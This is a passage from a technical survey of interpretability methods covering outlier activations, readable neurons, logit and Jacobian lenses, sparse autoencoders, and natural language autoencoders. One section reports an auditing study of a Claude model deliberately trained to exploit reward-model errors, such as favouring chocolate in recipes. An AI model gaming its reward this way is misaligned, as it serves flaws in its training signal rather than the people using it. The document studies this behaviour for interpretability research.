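Some coordinates stand out in trained models, although the rotation argument suggests that none should. Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer of their 200-million-weight model had between 20 and 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that reached values above 6. To test for a preferred basis more generally, they measured the *kurtosis* of each vector's entries, which shows how often extreme values occur. Kurtosis should be close to 3 if features point in random directions. The model's was far higher, and a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3.

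The conflict is only apparent, because the argument proves that the outputs don't depend on the choice of coordinates but doesn't cover how training picks the weights. Removing the coordinate-dependent parts of normalisation left the outliers in place, and further experiments made rounding an unlikely cause. That left Adam, the standard training method, as the main candidate. Adam rescales the update to each weight according to that weight's past gradients, so it treats the coordinates in which the weights are stored differently from any other set. A post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that small models trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam had no preferred basis in the stream.

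Some models also have a few far larger values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a value of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median was 0.2. At most four such values occurred among about 40,000. They were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token. None of these coordinates was among those with large values across many tokens, so the two kinds of outlier are distinct.

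A value this large looks like the most important content in the vector. To test this, the same team changed the massive values at the layer where they first appear:

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their average over other texts | 5.47 | 68.94% |

These values work like constants and carry almost no information about the text, but the model depends on them completely. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect.

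Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the constants through the network. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer's MLP adds them, the stream carries them, and the second-last layer's MLP cancels them. In every model the team examined, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary triggers them when placed first. Normalisation then removes most of the difference between one first token and another. A single value of 2,622 in a vector of 4,096 numbers makes the root mean square at least 41, so dividing by it shrinks a typical entry from 0.2 to less than 0.005. Later heads therefore receive nearly the same vector at that position whatever the text, and can direct attention there when it isn't needed elsewhere.

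Researchers disagree about whether models need the outliers. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-weight models with an extra normalisation after each component, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 520 and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. The heads still sent surplus attention to fixed positions. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that smaller models, given a separate protected channel for their answer, rebuilt the outlier inside that channel, which suggests that they do need it. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that large values keep neurons away from the bend in their activation curves, so that small changes in the input don't switch them on or off. Zeroing the six largest values in Pythia 160M cut its accuracy from 41 to 21 per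 cent, while zeroing six random ones left it at about 41. This shows that a trained model relies on the values, but a model trained differently might not. The 7-billion-weight models are better evidence on whether models need the outliers, because they worked without values of the usual size.

Which coordinates grow large depends mostly on chance. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed in their random seed, and the runs' top three coordinates had none in common. A rotation can also hide the outliers without changing the model's output. If it spreads the 2,622 evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each has a magnitude of about 41. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations this way so that each activation can be stored in four bits.

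### Features might not add up to the vector

The usual way to deal with superposition is to find a *dictionary*, a long list of directions where every activation vector is a weighted sum of a few of them. Sparse autoencoders learn such lists from data. This approach assumes that each feature is a single number, that a dot product with the feature's direction recovers this number, and that the features multiplied by their directions add up to the whole vector.

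The assumption of a single number could fail if, say, a model stored the time of day as a point on a circle. Specifying the point would take two coordinates, and neither would mean much alone. Some interpretability researchers think the assumption about the sum is weaker, and that it doesn't follow from the other two.

One counterexample is a model that represents 1,000 animals in a space of only 50 dimensions, which stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the direction for "elephant" to look up facts about elephants. Others read the direction for size, which the model also uses for houses and economies. In a version with only two attributes, size and furriness, the vector for "bear" could be (0.8, 0.6). When the model represents a bear, the vector is both 1 × bear and 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness. Adding all three features gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the actual vector.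 Halving every coefficient would correct the sum, but then the dictionary's coefficient for bear would be 0.5, while the circuit that looks up facts about bears reads 1.

A list of animals and a list of attributes each describe the vector perfectly, but each makes half of the circuits look complicated. A circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections when described in terms of animals, and a circuit that recognises elephants has fifty when described in terms of attributes.

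One objection is that the attributes are the real features and "elephant" is only a name for a common bundle of them. A model built this way has no separate marker for an elephant, so it couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit if both had the same attributes. Defenders of the example accept this but reply that some circuits still respond to that one bundle, and a description that lists fifty separate attributes makes those circuits hard to find. Similarly, anyone can describe a feature as a combination of neurons and learn little from it.

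The example is a thought experiment, and it is an open question how often real models work this way. If they do, a better method might be to first split the weights into simple computations and then find which directions each one takes as input.

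## Whether single neurons can be read

Rotating the residual stream leaves every neuron's activation unchanged, so a neuron's value, unlike a coordinate of the stream, could have a meaning of its own. In the early 2020s, many interpretability researchers came to think few neurons had a meaning people could state. Experiments from 2026 suggest that many neurons do, although they often measure something different from what earlier experiments measured.

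### Gated neurons

A GPT-2 neuron has one reading vector. The neurons in Llama, OLMo and Gemma have two, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains, and they multiply the two results. Leaving out constants, a neuron computes a gate value $g$ and an "up" value $u$ from the normalised stream $x$, and adds a multiple of one fixed output vector to the stream:

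$$g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x, \qquad a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad \text{output} = a\,w_{\text{out}}$$

In Llama and OLMo the curve is $\sigma(g) = g/(1+e^{-g})$, which has nearly the same shape as GPT-2's. A negative gate value therefore almost switches the neuron off:

| Gate value | Up value | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
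| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

A GPT-2 neuron's activation never falls below about −0.17, so it can subtract only a small multiple of its output vector, but a gated neuron can subtract as strongly as it adds. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that when a neuron activates strongly, its gate value is nearly always positive, while its up value is about equally likely to be positive or negative.

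Large positive and large negative activations also come from different inputs. The positive ones come from inputs that point along $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{up}}$, and the negative ones from inputs along $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$. The two reading vectors are roughly perpendicular in the models that paper surveyed. If they are equally long, their sum and difference are perpendicular too, because the dot product of the sum and difference is $|w_{\text{gate}}|^2 - |w_{\text{up}}|^2 = 0$. A gated neuron therefore works much like two detectors that share an output vector, one adding it and one subtracting it. Some researchers call these the neuron's two *poles*, and a description based only on the positive activations covers just one of them.

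### The case against neurons

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain such mixtures, because if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features.

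Two projects in 2023 tried to label neurons in bulk, with poor results. Cammarata describes both in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In one, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the other project, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. About 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

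Even the best of those descriptions did badly when tested more closely. OpenAI had scored each one by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlating the predictions with the real values. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing words that fitted each description, and separately collected text on which the neuron fired. On average, the neurons fired on 64 per cent of the words that fitted their descriptions, and only 50 per cent of the text they fired on matched the description. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

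The high scores came from an easy test. OpenAI scored each neuron's description on ten excerpts, five where the neuron activated most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Random excerpts rarely contain "2001", so the mistake goes unnoticed.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as described. For a neuron labelled "years", they ran prompts of the form "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's value with its value from a prompt about another year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that any of the neurons worked this way. But swapping one neuron would also fail if several neurons carried the year together, so the result is stronger evidence against one neuron per concept than against neurons having meanings.

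Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had also measured directly how many neurons a concept takes. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, they trained classifiers that used only a limited number of neurons and varied the limit. Describing neurons one at a time misses features that need several neurons. Findings like these led much of the field to switch from neurons to the features that sparse autoencoders learn.

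### A small circuit made of neurons

The switch from neurons to learned features rested partly on an unfair comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier studies compared learned features with the MLP's *output*, whose coordinates are those of the residual stream and therefore arbitrary. The paper uses the neurons' activations instead.

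Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. For 300 such pairs of sentences, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two verbs' logits. They kept the neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activations, and measured the logit difference $m$ on 40 new pairs. The *faithfulness* of a circuit $C$ compares it with the full model $M$ and with a version in which every neuron is at its average, written $\varnothing$:

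$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the right verb's score exceeds the wrong verb's by 4 in the full model, 0 in the fully averaged model and 3.8 in the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. The reverse test sets only the circuit to average values, which should eliminate the gap between the two verbs.

Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than those made of learned features. A better method of estimating contributions, called RelP, made neuron circuits about as small as feature circuits. RelP copies the attention fractions, the normalisation's divisor and part of each neuron's curve from the trace and holds them fixed, so the estimate requires mostly linear arithmetic. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The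 final tests used the original model, so the simplification affected only the choice of neurons.

Neurons have a practical advantage over learned features here because a circuit built from them needs no error term. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately, so a circuit built from its features has to include the remaining error, which nobody can interpret. The match in size is also good evidence that the model's computation is not spread across too many neurons to follow, at least for this behaviour.

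The neurons in a short list may still be unreadable. Arora and colleagues linked small sets of neurons to individual steps in a computation. They used prompts that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and found neurons for steps such as mapping the city to the state. Changing those neurons' activations changed the answer.

### What a neuron adds

Nearly all of the older work was about what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what a neuron contributes when it fires. For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. It pushes the model towards the token "John" in both cases, although its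 triggers make it look polysemantic.

In this example, the neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds the opposite of its output vector, and that opposite corresponds to "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires contained nothing about the name.

Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the J-lens, which turns a vector into a list of tokens, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This answers a further objection, that each layer might use its own code.

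This tidiness follows partly from the architecture. A neuron can only add multiples of one vector, so it can't contribute one concept to a prompt about software and an unrelated one to a prompt about the Bible unless each concept is already in that vector or its opposite. The experiment therefore shows that the vectors themselves are rarely mixtures of concepts the lens can detect. The lens might miss concepts that don't correspond to any tokens.

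Facts were harder to attribute to single neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. A reader of the trace should therefore expect to add up many small contributions, most of them relevant, rather than find one neuron that holds the answer. This would also explain why swapping one neuron's value so rarely changed an answer in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

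The triggers still look messy when researchers study them on their own. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to break down the texts that most strongly activate a neuron into simple conditions, then grouped these by meaning. It found an average of 2.2 to 2.5 groups per neuron in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama 3.1 8B. After several rounds of refinement, the correlation between its descriptions and the real activations averaged between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model and layer. These results are compatible with the 1 per cent figure, which is based on contributions rather than triggers. The password cracker and the Gospel would probably be two groups in *NeuronScope* but one concept when counted by contribution.

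Which count matters depends on the task. A trace already records that the neuron fired, so a reader following a particular output mainly needs to know what the neuron added. Predicting the model's behaviour on a new prompt requires knowing what makes the neuron fire. In their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons for steering a model's behaviour, which relies only on their effect, and for detecting harmful text, which relies on what triggers them. The output vectors steered about as well as methods that require training. The activations detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

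### Testing written descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model whose MLPs are split into experts. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later ones used its output, then grouped its activations into *modes* according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the team accepts that some neurons are polysemantic.

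AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions, which the team tested in three ways:

- A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Removing a neuron makes the language model's predictions worse, and putting the simulated values in its place recovered 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
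- The agents wrote new text from the description, and it made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 per cent figure overstates how good the descriptions are, for the same reason that undermined the 2023 scores. A random passage is unlikely to be about Colorado, so even a loose description separates the two kinds of text. The figure is also misleading when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 passage out of 100, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of passage. Among 10,000 passages, it would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly pick out 495 others, so only 16 per cent of its positive predictions would be right.

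The simulation is much better evidence, because the description has to produce values at particular tokens and the model's own predictions show whether those values are good enough. But it covers only the strong activations. Writing text that excites a neuron shows that the description names something the neuron responds to, but the neuron could also respond to other things.

### Whether superposition was the wrong diagnosis

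Cammarata, who worked on the early InceptionV1 research and co-authored Goodfire's paper, now thinks he and his colleagues misread their evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, with the car stored in a combination that later neurons could recover. But he writes that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

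He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features that help deep networks learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If having too few neurons causes superposition, neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

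His own explanation for most apparent polysemanticity is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gradually extends to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy" and extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the mixture was arbitrary. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

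The retraining experiment is strong evidence about InceptionV1, because it changed the architecture but kept the size and data the same. It is weaker evidence about other networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, another early image model, and found that the directions of greatest variation gave more complete and more understandable explanations than the neurons. AlexNet also lacks the newer architectural features, so the two results may not conflict. For language models, the case depends on the audit, which Cammarata presents as a rough indication in an informal essay.

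Even if single neurons can be read, the residual stream may still be in superposition, because far more neurons write to it than it has dimensions. Readable neurons would make superposition there more likely, since many of them would each write a separate concept.

### How much depends on the threshold

Cammarata says that the 90 per cent figure also depends on which activations count and on what one is willing to call a single thing. He describes a neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. It responds to one thing if only strong activations count, but to several related things if weak ones are included. In samples that he examined more closely, about 97 per cent were free of arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations.

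Goodfire defends a high threshold on the grounds that weak activations matter little. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. They also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Their descriptions are therefore most reliable for the roughly 6 per cent of a neuron's values that matter most.

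Weak activations can still add up. Suppose each of the 320 strong neurons adds a vector of length 1, each of the 3,776 weak ones adds a vector of length 0.1, and the directions are unrelated. The strong vectors then sum to a length of about $\sqrt{320} \approx 18$ and the weak ones to about $0.1\sqrt{3776} \approx 6$, a third as much. The small rise in loss suggests that the model can mostly do without the weak neurons' contribution, but loss is an average over many tokens. If it rose from 2 to 2.058, the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6 per cent, and the average wouldn't show whether the harm was spread evenly or mostly limited to a few unusual predictions.

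inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models. Goodfire had left one expert, which is active for every token, out of the count. With that expert included, its model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8, or 12 per cent if all of them are ranked together. In ordinary models without experts, the share was higher still. It fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose in every family:

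| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The number of neurons matters more to someone reading a trace than their share of the total, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for each token. The agreement circuit needs only 200 neurons because it only has to preserve one choice between two verbs. Preserving the model's predictions in general takes many more. An explanation of a single output may therefore be short even though a description of everything the model computed at that token would be very long.

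Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may look selective only because the router sends each expert a narrow range of text. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Goodfire's model might behave differently, since its router depends much less on which token it receives, but nobody has yet run this check on it.

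The choice of texts may matter as much as the threshold. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the descriptions tested on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, on tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. People want to read a model's internals largely because of such cases, and ordinary text contains few of them. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A description such as "fires on Colorado" adds little when the prompt is about Colorado. The "John" neuron does better by this standard, because its contribution would be clear even if neither prompt contained the name.

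## Translating intermediate vectors into words

Shone and Dunlap could name the "John" neuron because a lens turned its output vector into tokens. Researchers also apply lenses to whole vectors from the residual stream. This works even though the stream's coordinates are arbitrary, because a lens takes dot products between the stream and other vectors of the same model, and rotating all the vectors together doesn't change those products. The hard part is choosing which vectors to compare the stream with.

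### The logit lens

The model already contains one map from vectors to tokens, the unembedding. Training fits it to the final vector, but intermediate vectors have the same length, so a researcher can apply it to them too. This is the *logit lens*, which dates from 2020. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, $N$ is the final normalisation and the rows of $W_U$ are the tokens' unembedding vectors, the reading is

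$$\text{softmax}(W_U\, N(h_\ell))$$

The result is a ranked list of the tokens the model would predict if every layer after $\ell$ added nothing. In the worked pass with two tokens, the stream started as (1, 2), so the lens gives B a probability of 73 per cent at that point, although the neuron then changed the prediction to A.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face's site, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", and completing it takes two steps, from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight legs. At the last position, the lens gives tokens such as "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers. "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

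The lens assumes that the layers share coordinates, meaning that a middle layer stores "spider" along the same direction that the unembedding reads for the token "spider". This is plausible because whatever a layer writes stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it. But an early layer could write "spider" along some other direction, and a later MLP could read that direction and write the one that the unembedding needs. The model would work just as well, but the lens would show unrelated tokens until that MLP.

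This seems to happen in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On one passage, it gave nothing interpretable for the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-Neo before layer 21. The paper's *tuned lens* applies a learned correction at each layer, trained to make the reading match the model's final prediction. It gave readable tokens in the early layers as well.

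A lens can predict the output well but describe a layer's contents poorly. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried both lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying the planet Mars. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" for more than half of the network, then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through and never ranked "Mars" first. In the earliest layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage came from a constant that it adds to every vector. This constant reflects which tokens are likely in general, so it contains no information about the particular vector.

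### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. It instead shows which tokens the model would become more likely to output, now or later, if the vector contained slightly more of something.

Suppose we add a small vector $\delta$ to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The remaining layers turn it into a change in the final stream at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For a small enough $\delta$, the change is approximately a matrix times $\delta$:

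$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The matrix is called a *Jacobian*. Each entry records how fast one coordinate of the final stream changes with one coordinate of the earlier stream. In the worked pass, the neuron adds $(w_{\text{in}} \cdot h + b)\,w_{\text{out}}$ when it is active and nothing when it is inactive. The Jacobian is therefore

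$$I + w_{\text{out}} w_{\text{in}}^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \text{ when active,} \qquad I = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ when inactive.}$$

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things, the model's general tendency to express a concept and the particular use that this prompt makes of it. To isolate the general tendency, the team averaged over positions and over 1,000 texts:

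$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The lens then uses this one matrix in place of all the remaining layers:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\, N(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The logit lens is the special case $J_\ell = I$. If the neuron in the worked pass is active in half of all texts, the average matrix has rows (1.5, 1) and (−0.25, 0.5), and it turns (1, 2) into (3.5, 0.75). The J-lens therefore ranks A first, as the model does, whereas the logit lens ranked B first. If the stream instead starts as (0.2, 0.8), the neuron stays inactive and the model predicts B. The J-lens gives (1.1, 0.35) and wrongly ranks A first, because the average matrix still includes half the neuron's effect.

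*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, suggests why Jacobians work better than a trained map like the tuned lens. A trained map learns what the final layer usually contains when the model is processing a given topic, such as basketball, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing, so it stays closer to what the vector already contains.

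On the Gemma prompt about webs, *J-Space* reports that the J-lens shows "spiders" from layer 21 and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24, after which "legs" and "claws" rank above it. The logit lens showed the spider only after layer 26.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also show readings for concepts that the model never outputs. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, and it output only the count. In the middle layers, the lens shows that the task is counting, and "halfway" and "done" appear as the count goes on, although neither word is in the prompt or the output. "Thoughts", "consciousness" and "claude" also rank near the top. In the last few layers, the readings switch to the next token. The middle-layer readings fit the prompt well, but suggestive words are easy to over-interpret, and the word "introspect" could bring up "thoughts" without any introspection.

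The team therefore changed the vectors. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Each token has a J-lens direction, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. Let the columns of $V$ be the directions for "spider" and "ant", and let $c = V^{+}h$ be the amounts of each in the stream, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The team exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the vector alone:

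$$h' = h + V(c_{\text{swapped}} - c)$$

The answer changed to 6. Over 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this one produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals worked about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number. If the direction for "spider" had simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps would have worked at the same depth.

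### How much the Jacobian lens misses

The lens has more directions than the stream has dimensions, so almost any vector is a combination of those directions. The team counts only combinations with positive amounts of a few directions, usually at most 25, and calls the set of these combinations the *J-space*. The J-space part of a vector accounted for at most 10 per cent of its variance, so the lens cannot translate most of the stream.

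This small part has a disproportionate effect. For 90 two-step prompts, the team built a vector for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, without using the lens. Swapping only the J-space part of these vectors produced the intended answer 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28 per cent of the time, which fell to 6 per cent when the team held the concept's J-space part at its original value.

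The lens can only show concepts that have their own token. A "prompt injection", an instruction hidden in text that the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. The lens also doesn't show how the tokens it lists are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one fact or to three. At some positions, the team could not make sense of the top tokens.

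In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Either these layers contain little that tokens could express, or the average Jacobian is too crude across so many layers. *R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives good evidence that the lens is at least part of the problem. The post modifies the lens by changing how derivatives pass backwards through the network, using simplifications from RelP, the method that made neuron circuits so small. On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" first appears at layer 2 with the modified lens, compared with layer 14 with the J-lens. In nearly all the models tested, removing the modified lens's directions for such intermediate concepts also damaged the answers more than removing the J-lens's directions did. The modified lens did not improve readability on the smallest models.

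The *J++ lens* builds on this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. They therefore group each layer's activations into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. They also filter out spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer. In preliminary tests, they found intermediate concepts more reliably with it than with either earlier lens.

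Independent tests of the J-lens have had mixed results. The outside review reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts for the average. Its author expects the lens to miss some concepts and falsely show others, and considers it more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. *J-Lens*, a post by a self-described beginner, found that the lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token and the few after it at every layer of GPT-2 small. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues had also found their lens the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but they regard this as a virtue because they designed it for other purposes. The result for later tokens is harder to dismiss, but the post didn't test the lens's main use, finding unstated intermediate steps.

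### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) isn't limited to tokens, because it learns its own dictionary of directions. Its encoder computes a strength $f_i$ for each learned direction $d_i$, and the vector is the weighted sum of the directions plus an error $\varepsilon$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad h = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

There are usually many more directions than the stream has dimensions. In the classic version, each direction has length 1 and training minimises

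$$L = \lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. The learned directions have no names, so a person or a language model reads the texts in which each direction is strongest and writes a label for it. These labels can be wrong in the same ways as labels for neurons.

The loss has no term for the model's computation, and minimising it can give the wrong strength even in a simple case. If a vector consists of one direction with strength 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + 0.2f$, where $f$ is the SAE's estimate of the strength. This is lowest at $f = 0.9$, so the SAE underestimates by a tenth. Newer versions avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest strengths instead of penalising their sum.

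A worse distortion, called *feature absorption*, arises when one concept implies another. Suppose the model represents a spider as the sum of two perpendicular directions, "animal" and "spider", each with strength 1. An SAE with a separate direction for each concept has a penalty of $2\lambda$. If it learns a single direction halfway between the two, it reconstructs the vector just as well with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. It can keep an "animal" direction for other animals, but that direction will have a strength of zero whenever the text is about spiders. Someone who searched for "animal" would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the spider as an animal.

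One 2025 criticism of SAEs is that some of their directions are active on a large share of all tokens, which makes them hard to label from examples. These directions are probably not just a flaw of training, since SAEs learn almost none like them when retrained on activations with those directions removed. Another criticism from that year is that a sparse description of the activations doesn't make the computation sparse, because every direction at one layer could still depend on hundreds at the layer before. Related methods, including transcoders, try to address this by learning a sparse version of the computation itself.

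An SAE can also fail to reveal the concept that explains a model's behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find out why an altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such error was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Giving the agents an SAE did not reliably improve their success, whatever other tools they had. The SAE revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for errors in reward models, the idea that connected the model's odd habits. In earlier work, an SAE had helped when it was trained on the documents that had taught the model about these errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs on general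 text, which is closer to a real investigation, where nobody knows in advance which documents matter.

SAEs are still useful. According to the outside review of the J-lens, they probably capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens does, but also more unimportant ones and more noise.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own method describes a vector in sentences. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* turns a vector into text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into a vector. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the text must contain much of the information in the vector. Each round of training has four steps:

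1. The target model reads ordinary text, and the program copies a vector $h$ from one fixed layer.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives $h$ in place of one token's embedding and generates a description $z$.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target's layers up to the one that $h$ came from, reads only $z$ and computes a vector $\hat{h}$.
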